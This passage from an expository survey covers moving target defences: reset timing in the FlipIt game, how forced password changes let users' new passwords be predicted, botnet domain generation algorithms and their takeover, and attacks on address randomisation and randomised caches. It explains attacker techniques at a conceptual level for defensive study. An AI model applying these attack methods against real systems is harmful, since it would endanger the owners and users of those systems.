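The defender could instead draw the time until each reset from an exponential distribution with an average of 10 hours. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that the chance of a reset in the next hour is always about 9.5%, whether the last one was five minutes or two days ago. Knowing when the last reset happened therefore doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

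After taking the server, the attacker still holds it t hours later with probability e^(−t/10). If the attacker moves every d hours, averaging this probability over the d hours gives the share of time in control:

(1 − e^(−d/10)) / (d/10)

For d = 10, this is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The table compares it with fixed resets, for attackers who have and haven't learned the reset times.

| Attacker moves every | Fixed resets, times known | Fixed resets, times unknown | Memoryless resets |
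|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 hours | Nearly 100% | 75% | 79% |
| 10 hours | Nearly 100% | 50% | 63% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 25% | 43% |

*Share of time the attacker is in control when resets are 10 hours apart on average.*

Memoryless timing helps most when the attacker moves about as often as the defender. It makes little difference against a fast attacker, and even at 10 hours the attacker has control most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an attacker facing memoryless resets can do no better than move at regular intervals or not play. Observing the defence gives the attacker nothing to exploit, as with the minimax policy.

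Van Dijk and colleagues prove that regular resets with a random starting time work best against an attacker who gets no feedback and so can't learn. They beat every other policy that draws its intervals independently and has the same average rate. In the table, this attacker has control 63% of the time under memoryless resets, compared with 50% under regular ones.

In simulations, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time after each reset before starting a memoryless wait than by using memoryless timing alone. The fixed wait avoids wasteful resets in quick succession, and the attacker also moves less often. When the study appeared, nobody had worked out the best distribution of intervals against a learning attacker.

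Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply the game to the common practice of making employees change their passwords every 90 days. An attacker who steals a password can tell when it stops working, and people throughout the organisation usually know the 90-day rule. Bowers and colleagues recommend random intervals instead.

Their example assumes that a reset costs $17 in staff time and that controlling an email account is worth $2 a day to either side. If a stolen password costs the attacker $4, the defender's best memoryless policy is to reset it every 289 days on average. The defender then gains about 6 cents a day, whereas fixed 90-day resets would lose money. The attacker still gains $1.77 a day, roughly thirty times as much. Randomising the dates does little to help a defender whose resets cost four times as much as the attacks.

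### Making attacks unprofitable

If stealing each password in the example costs the attacker $20, random resets every 10 days on average leave no profit, so a rational attacker stops attacking. This deterrence depends on the cost of an attack and the frequency of resets, and it can work even if the attacker knows exactly when the resets will happen.

In FlipIt, fixed resets every 10 hours deter any attacker whose cost per move exceeds the value of 10 hours of control. If the attacker can't learn the reset times, the cost only has to exceed the value of 5 hours. The defender therefore has to reset twice as often to deter an attacker who learns them.

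Bowers and colleagues give the example of a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys, each worth $4 a year to a thief, who has to spend $10,000 per attack. Replacing a key costs the company $1. It has to replace the keys every three months to deter a thief who can learn the schedule, but only every six months to deter one who can't, so the thief's ability to learn costs the company an extra $2 per key per year.

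FlipIt assumes that an attack succeeds immediately. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) extends the game so that attacks take a random amount of time and go faster after the attacker's first success. The defender can use an ordinary reset, which takes back control but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact, or a "morph", which re-randomises the system. A morph also takes back control, but it cancels any attack in progress and returns the attacker to the slower initial speed.

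Jones and colleagues prove that resets at regular intervals can deter a rational attacker. If attacks have a fixed cost and a finite average duration, there is always an interval between resets at which the attacker's expected profit is zero. Shortening the interval far enough turns that into an expected loss.

Suppose an attack's duration follows the memoryless distribution with an average of 10 hours, and starting an attack costs as much as 2 hours of control is worth. A successful attacker keeps control until the next reset. To break even, the attacker has to keep control for 2 hours on average, which happens when resets are about 3.8 hours apart. If automation cuts the cost of an attack to a tenth, the defender has to reset about every 24 minutes. If attacks were free, no reset rate would be fast enough to make them unprofitable. The proof therefore gives the defender little assurance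 against an attacker who can repeat an attack for almost nothing.

Learning the schedule can still help the attacker if attacks take a predictable amount of time. Suppose every attack takes exactly three quarters of the time between resets. An attacker who starts at each reset is in control for the last quarter of every interval. An attacker who waits slightly more than a quarter of an interval before starting will succeed just after the next reset, and so control almost all of every second interval. This doubles the time in control with half as many attacks. Jones and colleagues show that waiting brings no benefit if success is always most likely early in an attack, as with the memoryless distribution. When that condition does not hold, their model leaves out attackers who work out the schedule during play.

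Jones and colleagues also compared the lowest cost of deterring an attacker with and without morphs. For many combinations of costs and attack speeds, morphs saved nothing because frequent ordinary resets were enough. Morphs were worthwhile when they cost little more than a reset or slowed the attacker a lot. As the costs and speeds varied, the best policy often jumped from using no morphs to using almost nothing else. They acknowledge that the costs and speeds were invented rather than measured, so a particular defender can't use these results to choose between those policies.

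### Learning on both sides

In all these models, the defender follows a rule fixed in advance. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019), the attacker and the defender both learn through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

The players competed for ten servers over 1,000 time steps. The attacker could probe one server per step. Each probe raised the chance that the next would capture that server, from about 5% on the first probe to 39% on the tenth. The defender could wipe and reinstall one server per step. This erased the attacker's progress but took the server offline for seven steps, and the attacker earned rewards for offline servers as well as captured ones.

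Eghtesad and colleagues started with simple handwritten strategies. They trained a new attacker against the best available mix of defences, then a new defender against the best available mix of attacks, and repeated this until neither side improved. This took about four rounds of training for each player.

Every four steps, one of the handwritten defences wiped a server chosen uniformly at random. The best handwritten attacker scored 65 against it, but the trained attacker scored 87. Against the trained defender, the attacker's score settled at 46 to 49 in repeated runs. The uniform choice was unpredictable, but the defence often took a healthy server offline while a captured one kept running.

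A defence with very little randomness did far better. It wiped the most-probed server every four steps, using chance only to break ties, and held the trained attacker to 45. That attacker had trained against a mix of defences, so one trained specifically against this rule might have beaten it. The defender also saw every probe, which real defenders can't count on. Still, the large gap suggests responding to evidence of an attack can matter more than being unpredictable.

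### Repeated plans on a power grid

A defender who always picks the best response to current conditions can become predictable even without following a schedule. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, October 2026) examines this problem in electricity grids, where an attacker feeds false sensor readings to the grid's operators. The false readings must be consistent with the physics of the grid to escape detection, so the attacker needs an accurate model of it. The defender can make that model out of date by adjusting the reactance of some power lines, which is part of their opposition to alternating current. A standard check for bad data is then more likely to catch the false readings.

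Most existing methods calculate one best set of adjustments for each pattern of electricity demand. When similar demand recurs, the adjustments are nearly identical, and an attacker who records enough measurements can learn them. Xiao and Weng instead trained a generative model to propose five good sets of adjustments for any situation, and the defender can pick one at random.

They tested this on a simulated grid with 118 connection points, where demand varied slightly around a set of typical patterns. The attacker trained a neural network on past measurements and used it to construct false readings. The check caught fewer of these when the attacker had more measurements. The detection rate fell fastest when the defender used a conventional method with one plan per situation, and stayed highest when the defender drew at random from the generated plans.

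This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the new model's plans were also better individually. They caught 98.5% of false readings from an attacker using the old grid model, compared with 95.7% for the conventional method. A fairer test uses the same five plans and compares drawing one at random with always picking the best. Random draws kept detection substantially higher as the attacker gathered data, both for these plans and for plans from a second, weaker generator. Always picking the best plan gave the attacker more repetition to learn from.

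Random draws slowed the attacker's learning but didn't stop it. Five equally likely plans provide only about 2.3 bits of entropy, and an attacker might learn to recognise each one when similar demand recurs. Xiao and Weng leave the study of attackers who recognise recurring configurations to future work.

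## Rotated secrets that were predicted in practice

The attackers in those studies existed only in models and simulations. In practice, forced password changes and malware that keeps changing its contact addresses have given people chances to infer the next value from old ones or from the rule that generates each value.

### Forced password changes

Many organisations have made people replace their passwords every few months, on the theory that this shuts out anyone who stole the old one. Bowers and colleagues assume this in their password example, where a thief must pay $4 again after every reset. But a thief who can work out the new password from the old one pays almost nothing.

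In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) measured how often a user's new password could be guessed from an old one. Their university made staff and students change the password for their email, payroll and other services every three months. It gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, with 4 to 15 successive passwords per account. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that lets a computer check a guess but doesn't directly reveal the password. Using standard cracking tools, the researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords. This gave them 7,752 accounts to study, each with at least one recovered password that the user had later replaced.

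For each account, the researchers treated one recovered password as stolen and tried to find a later one. They compiled 534 small changes that users might make, such as capitalising a letter, adding one to a digit or moving the digits from the end to the front, and tried them in sequences of up to three. A program learned which changes to try first from four fifths of the accounts, and they tested it on the remaining fifth. They proved that finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to do it, but an approximate order was good enough.

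The search found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. These figures apply to an attacker who can check unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen file encrypted with the new password. A login page usually locks the account after a few wrong guesses, but with a shorter list of the 50 most useful changes, five guesses were enough for 13% of accounts and ten for 18%.

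People who had made small changes before tended to do so again. The full search succeeded 63% of the time on accounts with an earlier change of this kind. A thief who has seen two of a user's old passwords therefore knows something about how the user chooses new ones.

### Why the new password adds so little entropy

After a password change, the account's protection against an attacker who knows the old password depends on the entropy that remains in the new one. Suppose a user adds one to the final digit half the time, changes the punctuation mark a quarter of the time, and repeats the last digit a quarter of the time. If each option leads to a single new password, the remaining entropy is 1.5 bits and the attacker needs at most three guesses. If a computer instead picked eight characters at random from the 94 on a standard keyboard, the new password would have about 52 bits of entropy,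 however many old passwords the attacker had seen.

Real users vary more than this, but their habits are still easy to recognise. Adding one to a digit accounted for about 6% of the password pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested. Moving a punctuation mark one key to the right accounted for another 2%.

A password that is hard to guess on its own can still be easy to predict from the previous one. Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into fifths by the estimated entropy of their passwords. The full search succeeded in 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth and 22% in the next, but 40% to 44% in each of the three strongest. They suggest that people who have put effort into a good password may not want to do it again three months later, though they didn't test this explanation.

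The 41% figure leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers couldn't crack at all, and those users may have been more careful. Counting every omitted account as a failure would lower the success rate to about 31%. But the researchers often had to predict a password several changes after the stolen one, which is probably harder than predicting the next one. They also tried only simple edits, and expected a broader search to do considerably better.

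Forced changes defeated this particular search in most accounts, but Zhang and colleagues still thought it might be appropriate to drop them, perhaps in return for requiring a much stronger password at the start. They advised against rejecting new passwords that resemble old ones, because users would struggle to understand which passwords the system would reject and why.

### What the US standard now requires

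*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current US government standard, forbids services from requiring periodic password changes, which the previous edition only advised against. Services must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

NIST explained in its FAQ on that earlier edition that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and that the replacements are often similar to the old ones, for instance with a number increased. It said that changing passwords therefore creates a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity, but they couldn't test whether expiry also leads people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable data from a system without it.

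The same problem can occur when a service forces users to change their passwords after a theft. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues requires services to check new passwords against a list of common and compromised ones, but the check compares whole passwords, so a user whose password was stolen could pass by changing one digit. The standard also requires services to allow password managers, many of which can generate a random replacement. This solves the prediction problem because the user no longer chooses the password.

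### Malware that changes its contact addresses

Criminals who run botnets use a moving target against defenders, who try to learn how it moves. A botnet is a network of infected computers, or bots, that take orders from a criminal's control server. If the bots always contact the same domain name, defenders can cut them off by having that name blocked or taken over.

To avoid this, many operators build a domain generation algorithm into their malware. Each bot runs the algorithm, usually with the date as its input or "seed", and gets a fresh list of domain names. It tries them until a control server responds. The operator runs the same algorithm, registers one of the names and waits for the bots to connect. If defenders block that name, the operator can register another. UC Santa Barbara (2013) notes in lecture slides that the operator needs only one of the names, while defenders have to register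 them all.

Every infected machine carries a copy of the algorithm, so researchers can obtain the malware, work out the rule and calculate the names for any future date. The names may look random, but when the date is the only seed, they have no entropy for anyone who knows the rule. Kerckhoffs warned against designs like this, which depend on keeping the algorithm secret because they have no secret key.

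Prediction of this kind has worked on a large scale. Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, reimplemented the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants and calculated in advance every domain name the malware could generate. They then checked who, if anyone, had registered more than 18 million of those names, which let them reliably identify malware campaigns. Early domain-generating malware used these names only as a backup, but by 2016 several new botnets used them as their main way to reach the bots.

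### Conficker and the cost of a long list

Conficker was a worm that infected Windows computers from late 2008. According to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009), soon after discovering each of the first two variants, researchers worked out how it generated domain names and began registering those names before the operators could. They first bought the names as ordinary customers, but buying 500 a day would have cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely. They then got help from the organisations that run the domain name system. By 12 February 2009, the defenders had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009).

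The operators responded with a variant that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. The defenders had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block the names, according to the lessons-learned report of the Conficker Working Group (2010), the coalition that led the effort. The group says it had an "impressive amount of success". One company that supported 15 top-level domains, including .org, told InternetNews.com (*Conficker*) that it had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected the total to pass a million within the year.

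The longer list made it much more expensive to act on the predictions, although the names were no harder to predict. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues calculate in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that registering all of the names at market prices would have cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. The operators had only needed to make an easy change to their code. Blocking also had to be nearly perfect, because even if defenders blocked 99% of the names, the operators could still choose from 500 a day, as many as the first two variants had produced together.

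Conficker's operators also stopped relying on domain names alone. ICANN coordinates the domain name system, and its *Conficker Summary and Review* records that the later variant began using peer-to-peer contact, which lets infected machines communicate directly with one another even when domain names are blocked.

### Torpig and a seed from Twitter

Torpig was a botnet that stole bank details and passwords. Its bots calculated a new domain name each week and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz, in that order. If none of those worked, they tried a daily name and then a few fixed addresses. Its operators usually registered the weekly .com name, but not far in advance.

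Stone-Gross and colleagues registered the .com and .net names that Torpig bots would look up during three consecutive weeks, starting on 25 January 2009. They also knew how a Torpig control server should reply, so the bots accepted theirs as genuine. A bot tries the names in order and stops when it gets a valid answer, so the bots never reached the .biz names, which the criminals already owned. Defenders who can imitate the control server therefore only have to own a name that comes before the operator's, whereas defenders who can only block names have to block the whole list.

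Stone-Gross and colleagues received data from about 182,800 infected machines. Their control was due to last three weeks, but it ended after ten days when the operators sent the bots a new version with a different rule, which immediately made the researchers' predictions out of date. The operators could do this because the software that had installed Torpig gave them a separate channel to the same machines. The researchers don't know why the operators waited so long.

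*Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (2011), by the same team, reports that the botnet had survived "virtually unscathed", with about 50,000 infected machines online at a time in November 2009. Several months after the takeover, the operators had also adopted a better-encrypted protocol, which made their server harder to imitate. This was hardening rather than movement, because it made a correctly predicted name less useful to anyone else. The team couldn't tell whether the change was a response to the takeover.

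Torpig's operators also tried to make some of their domain names unpredictable. In May 2009, *Big up to torpig authors* (Biehn, 2009) reported the research team's finding that an updated algorithm used Twitter search trends as well as the date. This algorithm chose the websites that infected new victims, not the control server. Defenders couldn't be sure of future search trends, so they could no longer calculate a single name in advance.

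But the trends contributed only one byte to the seed, or at most 8 bits of entropy, so defenders could have listed all 256 candidate names for a given date and ending. At the prices Stone-Gross and colleagues give, registering them all would have cost about $1,300 to $2,600. The real entropy was probably lower. Lamb (2009) pointed out in a reply to Biehn that "Swine Flu" had been at the top of the trends for days.

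A public seed also restricts the operators, who learn it at the same moment as everyone else and can't register the right name early. Once the seed appears, both sides can predict the name equally well and race to register it.

Defenders can sometimes do without predictions. Because operators register only a few of the generated names, bots keep looking up names that don't exist. Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues (2012), in *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, use these failed look-ups to detect infected machines without knowing the algorithm. A longer list of generated names can make this easier, because each bot may fail more often before it finds its server.

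### What a truly random replacement achieves

An authenticator app calculates each six-digit code from the current time, much as Torpig calculated its domain names, but it also uses a secret key that only the app and the service hold. Without the key, old codes and knowledge of the rule don't help an attacker predict the next code. Torpig's operators couldn't have kept such a key secret, because every bot would have needed a copy.

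Services also use short-lived credentials, such as a random access token that lets a program use an account for an hour. When the token expires, the program has to get a new one. If the new token is also random, having the old one doesn't help a thief guess it.

Expiry limits how long a stolen secret is useful, while unpredictability keeps the thief from using it to predict the next one. The forced password changes provided expiry, but often not unpredictability. A random password that never changes is hard to predict, but a thief who copies it can use it indefinitely.

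As with other changes, the benefit of expiry depends on how long the attack takes. If someone steals a one-hour token at a random moment, an attack that takes 50 minutes has a one in six chance of finishing in time, but an automated attack that takes a few seconds will almost always succeed. Zhang and colleagues quote a defender of password expiry who concedes that it doesn't help against an attacker who means to do all the damage right away.

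Expiry also works only if the thief has lost access to the place where the secrets are. Torpig's bots copied passwords from web forms and from the browser's password manager, and every 20 minutes they uploaded what they had collected. Suppose a service gave the user of an infected computer a new random password every hour, and the user entered it immediately. The criminals would have each password within 20 minutes, so they could get into the account at least two thirds of the time without guessing anything. Changing the password works only once the malware is gone, or if the user does it from a clean machine and stays off the infected one. Revoking a person's or an AI agent's credentials after an alert has the same limit, because an intruder who can still reach the place where new credentials arrive can take the replacements.

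## Learning the current configuration before it changes

Any attacker can succeed without predicting the next configuration if they can learn the current one and use it before it changes, like the thief who takes each new password as it arrives.

Let L be the time from the attacker's first useful observation to the completed attack, and let T be the interval between changes. Changing the configuration is sure to stop the attack only if L is longer than T. If L is shorter and the attacker makes that first observation at a random moment, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − L/T.

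Time counts towards L only after the attacker learns something that the next change will make out of date. Months spent finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it don't count if the flaw is still there after the change. Evans and colleagues point out that software can automatically turn the result of a probe into a finished exploit, which cuts L to about two round trips across the network. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, L is 40 milliseconds. Against a defender who draws a new key every 100 milliseconds, such an attack would work 60% of the time, and three attempts would give the attacker a 94% chance of getting in.

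### How attackers learn a memory layout

With ordinary address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a server can keep the same memory layout for weeks. Attackers have found several ways to learn the layout in much less time.

The simplest way to learn the configuration is to guess it, as in the 216-second attack on an Apache web server. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues had to guess only 16 bits of a 32-bit address. The top four bits were fixed so that programs could reserve large blocks of memory, and the bottom twelve because memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes. Each wrong guess crashed a process, but Apache then started another with the same layout.

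Shacham and colleagues averaged about 150 guesses a second. Brad, writing on a security mailing list, objected that this speed depended on an Apache server set up to accept 150 connections at once, and that other services behave differently. That is a fair objection to the 216-second figure, but at a tenth of the speed the attack would still take only 36 minutes, well within the life of a server process. They had also added the flaw to Apache, modelling it on a real one in an Oracle add-on, because the current version of Apache had no known flaw of this kind.

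An administrator who notices the crashes can either take the server offline, which denies service to everyone, or leave it up and let the guessing continue. Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to move to 64-bit machines, which have room for many more random bits.

Raising the layout's entropy from 16 bits to 28 doesn't help if the program leaks an address. The version of ASLR that Shacham and colleagues attacked moves each large area of memory as a block, so one leaked address reveals the position of everything in that area. Evans and colleagues describe such a leak, which Strackx and others demonstrated. A program copies some text without marking where it ends, and when it later prints the text, it also prints the neighbouring memory, which may contain an address. The attacker needs one reply from the program to learn the layout and one more message to use it.

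Defenders responded with finer randomisation, which shuffles the pieces of code inside each area so that a single address reveals little. Snow, Monrose and colleagues (2013) defeated this in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* with a script that runs in the victim's web browser and uses a flaw to read memory repeatedly. The script follows the addresses it finds from one page of code to the next, then assembles the exploit on the spot from the code it has read. Finer shuffling gives the script more to read, but the layout doesn't change while it reads.

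An attacker who can't read memory can watch for crashes instead, as in the byte-by-byte attack from *Hacking Blind*. The automated version of this attack took over a web server in under 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes, without a copy of the server's program.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, has a randomised layout too, but it usually changes only when the machine restarts. *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad* (Maar, Giner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the 127 Linux kernel defences it examined let a program already running on the machine locate sensitive kernel data by timing memory accesses. The attacks took between 0.3 and 17.8 seconds. On some phones the attacker doesn't need to learn the randomised layout. Seth Jenkins of Google's Project Zero reported in November 2025 that Linux on Arm processors keeps a second view of physical memory at a fixed address.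 Google's Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical location at every start. The kernel's data therefore has a predictable address in the second view, however well the phone randomises the kernel's usual addresses.

In all these cases T is so long that the defender would have to change the layout thousands of times more often to have a chance of stopping the attacker. Designers of randomised processor caches, by contrast, tried to work out how often the layout needs to change.

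### A safe rate for a processor cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The largest cache on a chip usually serves all its processor cores, so a spy program on one core shares it with a victim on another. Each block of data, called a line, can go into only one set, a small group of typically 16 slots. The spy fills a set with its own lines, lets the victim run, and then times reading those lines back. If one is slow to read, the victim has probably used that set and pushed the spy's line out. Attackers have recovered encryption keys from patterns in which sets a victim uses.

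The spy first needs enough lines of its own that fall into the same set as the victim's. Such a group is called an eviction set, and it is easy to find on an ordinary cache because a line's address determines its set in a fixed way.

Qureshi (2018) proposed *CEASER*, which encrypts each address with a secret key and uses the result to choose the cache set. With a fixed key, the best algorithm then known could still find an eviction set in an 8 MB cache in 22 seconds. CEASER therefore also changes the key and moves the lines to their new sets gradually, by default one line for every 100 cache accesses. Qureshi calculated that an attack would then take more than 100 years to succeed, with programs running 1.1% slower.

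The 100-year figure depended on how the algorithm searched. A 1 MB cache has 16,384 lines in 1,024 sets of 16. At the 1% rate, CEASER moves every line within about 1.64 million accesses, so the attacker has to finish before then. The attacker starts with n random lines and hopes that 17 of them fall into one set, which is one more than the set can hold. The known algorithm then set aside one line at a time and tested the rest, which took about n² accesses. This limited n to 1,280. The chance that 17 of 1,280 random lines fall into the same set is about 1 in 28 billion, so the attacker's starting lines almost never included such a group.

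A year later, *New Attacks and Defense for Encrypted-Address Cache* (Qureshi, 2019) described a faster search. It splits the lines into 17 groups and sets aside one group at a time. About 37% of the groups contain none of the lines the attacker is looking for, so the attacker can discard them. The search takes about 37 × n accesses instead of n². Within the same limit, the attacker can start with about 44,000 lines, which is more than the cache can hold, so at least one set is certain to overflow.

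| Rate of moving lines | Search algorithm | Time for the attack to succeed (8 MB cache) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Old | More than 100 years |
| 1% | New | Less than 1 second |
| 10% | New | 27 minutes |
| 20% | New | 9 days |
| 30% | New | 23 years |
| 35% | New | More than 100 years |

At 35%, the attacker with a 1 MB cache gets about 46,800 accesses and can start with about 1,265 lines, almost exactly the old limit. The new search was 35 times faster on a cache of this size, so the defender had to move lines 35 times as often. This raised the average slowdown to 6% and nearly doubled the power the cache uses when active. *New Attacks and Defenses for Randomized Caches*, a separate 2019 study, reported an average overhead of about 20% for protecting CEASER.

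An eviction set lasts less than a millisecond before the cache lines move again and the attacker has to start over. But at the 1% rate, the attacker could find another one within a second.

In October 2018, Qureshi posted a version of the problem on a website for mathematical puzzles to find out whether a still faster search was possible. The best answers were about as efficient as the new algorithm. That was some reassurance, but the 2019 paper also showed that an attacker can often skip the search. Many caches make room by throwing out the line that has gone unused longest. If 17 lines compete for 16 slots under this rule and the attacker reads them in order, each read pushes out the line that comes next. All 17 are slow to read, so the attacker can pick them out immediately. To keep ahead of this attack, CEASER would have to move more than six lines every time a program used the cache.

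Choosing T therefore means estimating how fast attackers can learn. Qureshi made this estimate carefully, with assumptions that favoured the attacker in other respects, but it proved wrong within about a year because Qureshi had assumed that the best published algorithm was the best possible one.

### Designs that don't depend on one algorithm

Qureshi's answer was CEASER-S, which splits the cache into two halves with different keys. Any line can go into either half, and Qureshi assumed that an attacker would need lines that collide with the victim's line in both. In a cache with 1,024 sets, about one random line in a million collides in both, compared with one in a thousand before the split. At the 1% rate, even an attacker with a perfect search algorithm would get only one millisecond of exposure every 18 years on a 1 MB cache.

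This time the flawed assumption was that the attacker needs a reliable eviction set. A line that collides with the victim's line in only one half of the cache still evicts it some of the time. *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks!* (2020) reports that an attacker on CEASER-S can find a set that works 30% of the time in as few as 350,000 accesses. Even on a 1 MB cache, the 1% remapping rate allows 1.64 million accesses before the mapping changes.

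The same study applied the idea to ScatterCache, a design that gives each line a different possible place in every part of the cache. Its designers had estimated that an attacker would need about 275 addresses to push out a line 99% of the time, and that finding them would take 33.5 million evictions. An attacker who accepts a 30% chance needs only 68 addresses and 1.1 million evictions, and using that smaller set 20 times in a row raises the chance above 99%.

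Purnal, Giner and colleagues, in *Systematic Analysis of Randomization-based Protected Cache Architectures*, reduced the number of accesses some attacks need from more than 10^30 to fewer than 10^7, again using lines that collide only part of the time. They also broke the cipher in CEASER-S, finding weaknesses that let an attacker find eviction sets so quickly that even frequent key changes gave no protection. Qureshi had argued that a light, fast cipher would be enough because attackers never see the encrypted addresses.

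Saileshwar and Qureshi (2020), in *MIRAGE*, count five moves in this contest, alternating between faster attacks and new defences, and propose a design to end it. In Mirage, a new line pushes out a line chosen at random from the entire cache rather than from one set, so a spy who loses a line learns nothing about which address the victim used. They argue that the design would hold even against a hypothetical attacker who could learn an eviction set from a single collision, because collisions within a set should happen about once in 10^17 years. They estimated that Mirage would reduce speed by 2% and require 17–20% more storage.

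Mirage removes the information that earlier attacks used from what the attacker can observe, so it doesn't depend on changing its configuration before the attacker learns it. An attacker can still fill much of the cache with its own lines and count how many disappear, which shows how heavily the victim is using the cache. Researchers disagree about how much this reveals. Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum*, defend their earlier report of recovering an encryption key from Mirage in this way. *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) rejects the claim about the key, but accepts that any randomised cache leaks some information if programs share the whole cache.

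Bhatla, Bhavsar and colleagues (2025) find in their survey, *SoK*, that no single feature of randomised caches is enough on its own. They also find that only caches that at least partly separate the space available to different programs stop the spy from measuring the victim's overall use. This separation is closer to hardening than to movement, and it works because the victim can no longer push out the spy's lines.

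### Changing whenever something might leak

A defender can also make a change whenever the attacker could have learned something, which avoids having to guess how fast the attacker learns. In *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*, Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues (2015) present TASR, a system that does this by moving a program's code to a new random place whenever the program produces output.

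A remote attacker can learn an address only from the program's output, and can use it only by sending something back. By the time the reply arrives, TASR has moved the code, so T is shorter than L even if the attacker's software works instantly. TASR slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 2.1% on average. Those programs spend most of their time calculating, though, and TASR would probably slow a busy web server more, because the server sends output constantly.

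The argument holds only if the attacker is outside the program. In the attack by Snow and colleagues, a browser script reads memory and acts on what it finds from inside the same program, so it may never produce output that would trigger a change. TASR also moves only code, so it does not affect attacks on a program's data, and it needs the program's source code to track every stored address.

The Morpheus processor uses a fast timer instead. In *Morpheus*, Gallagher, Biernacki and colleagues (2019) describe a chip that encrypts a program's code and stored addresses, shifts their locations, and re-randomises all of this every 50 milliseconds while the program runs. Doing it in hardware kept the slowdown to about 1%. They estimated that an attacker would need at least 5,000 times the interval between changes, or just over four minutes.

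That also assumes a limit on how fast the attacker learns, but with a much wider margin than CEASER had. A 5,000-fold margin would have been enough against the search that was 35 times faster, but not against an improvement like the one Purnal and colleagues reported, from 10^30 accesses to 10^7.

Morpheus had an unusually public test in 2020, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-month bug bounty that offered outside security researchers money for breaking into several experimental secure processors. More than 500 people spent a total of over 13,000 hours on it. They found ten serious vulnerabilities across the programme, but nobody broke into Morpheus.

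This is better evidence than a designer's own estimate, because the participants had a reason to succeed and could adapt to what they saw. But it doesn't show that the rapid changes were what stopped them. Morpheus also encrypts addresses, and that alone might have been enough to defeat attackers who had three months to work on an unfamiliar chip. The design protects against attacks that take over a program's flow of instructions, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who log in with a stolen password or slip commands into a database query. The participants were also people, and AI agents may work much faster.

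### What frequent changes cost

Evans and colleagues report that drawing a new instruction-set key every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. The laboratory attack on such keys made 24 probes a second, so an attacker working at that rate would get only two or three probes per key, too few to find even a four-byte key piece by piece. But 100 milliseconds may still be long enough for an attacker who needs just one revealing probe, and Evans and colleagues think changing fast enough to stop this would slow most services too much.

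Estimates of how much randomised caches slow a processor have tended to be optimistic. Designers usually measure the slowdown in a simulator, which leaves out much of the detail of a real chip. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built four of the designs into a working processor on a reprogrammable chip and ran complete benchmark programs on it.

| Design | Slowdown its designers reported | Slowdown in hardware | After redesign |
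|---|---|---|---|
| CEASER-S (1% rate) | Under 1% | 19% | 9–11% |
| ScatterCache | 2% | 4–7% | Not redesigned |
| Mirage | 2% | 32–35% | 13–15% |

Most of the performance loss in CEASER-S came from a slower clock. The cache keeps serving programs while it moves lines, so it has to compare every incoming request with the lines in transit. The wiring for those comparisons lengthened the slowest path through the chip, which limits the clock speed. The processor's top clock speed fell by 18%, even though the cache moves only one line per 100 accesses. Wang and colleagues recovered much of that speed by making all requests wait while a line moves. ScatterCache, which they built without line movement, lost only 1% of its clock speed.

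So the ability to change a running system can add a lot of overhead even when changes are rare. These are research prototypes, and a commercial chipmaker could probably do better. But the comparison is a reason to treat a simulated overhead of 1% or 2% with some caution, including the Morpheus figure if it came from a similar study.

### When changing makes things worse

A defender who does all this can still end up less secure than before. Anderson and Mitchell of Sandia National Laboratories study this possibility in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, using a model of a server that rotates among several operating systems. The attacker wants to stay on the server undetected for some time. Each change of system removes the attacker's malicious software, so the attacker has to reinstall it and risk detection each time.

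Their formula for the attacker's chance of success is

a = (1 − (1 − e)^o) × (1 − p)^i, where i = (c/h) × (o/2)

Here o is the number of configurations, e is the chance that the attacker has an exploit for a given one, p is the chance of detection at each installation, and i is the number of installations, which depends on how long the operation lasts (c) and how long each configuration runs (h). The first part of the formula grows with the number of configurations, because the attacker is more likely to have an exploit for at least one. The second part shrinks, because the attacker has to install the software more often.

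Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of having an exploit for each system, runs a 1% risk of detection per installation, and needs eight hours on a server that changes every hour. With a single configuration, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time. With twelve, the attacker succeeds 44% of the time, which is the best case for the attacker. The defender needs nearly 60 configurations to bring the success rate back down to that of a single one. With twelve configurations, changing every 15 minutes instead of every hour only lowers the rate to about 10%.

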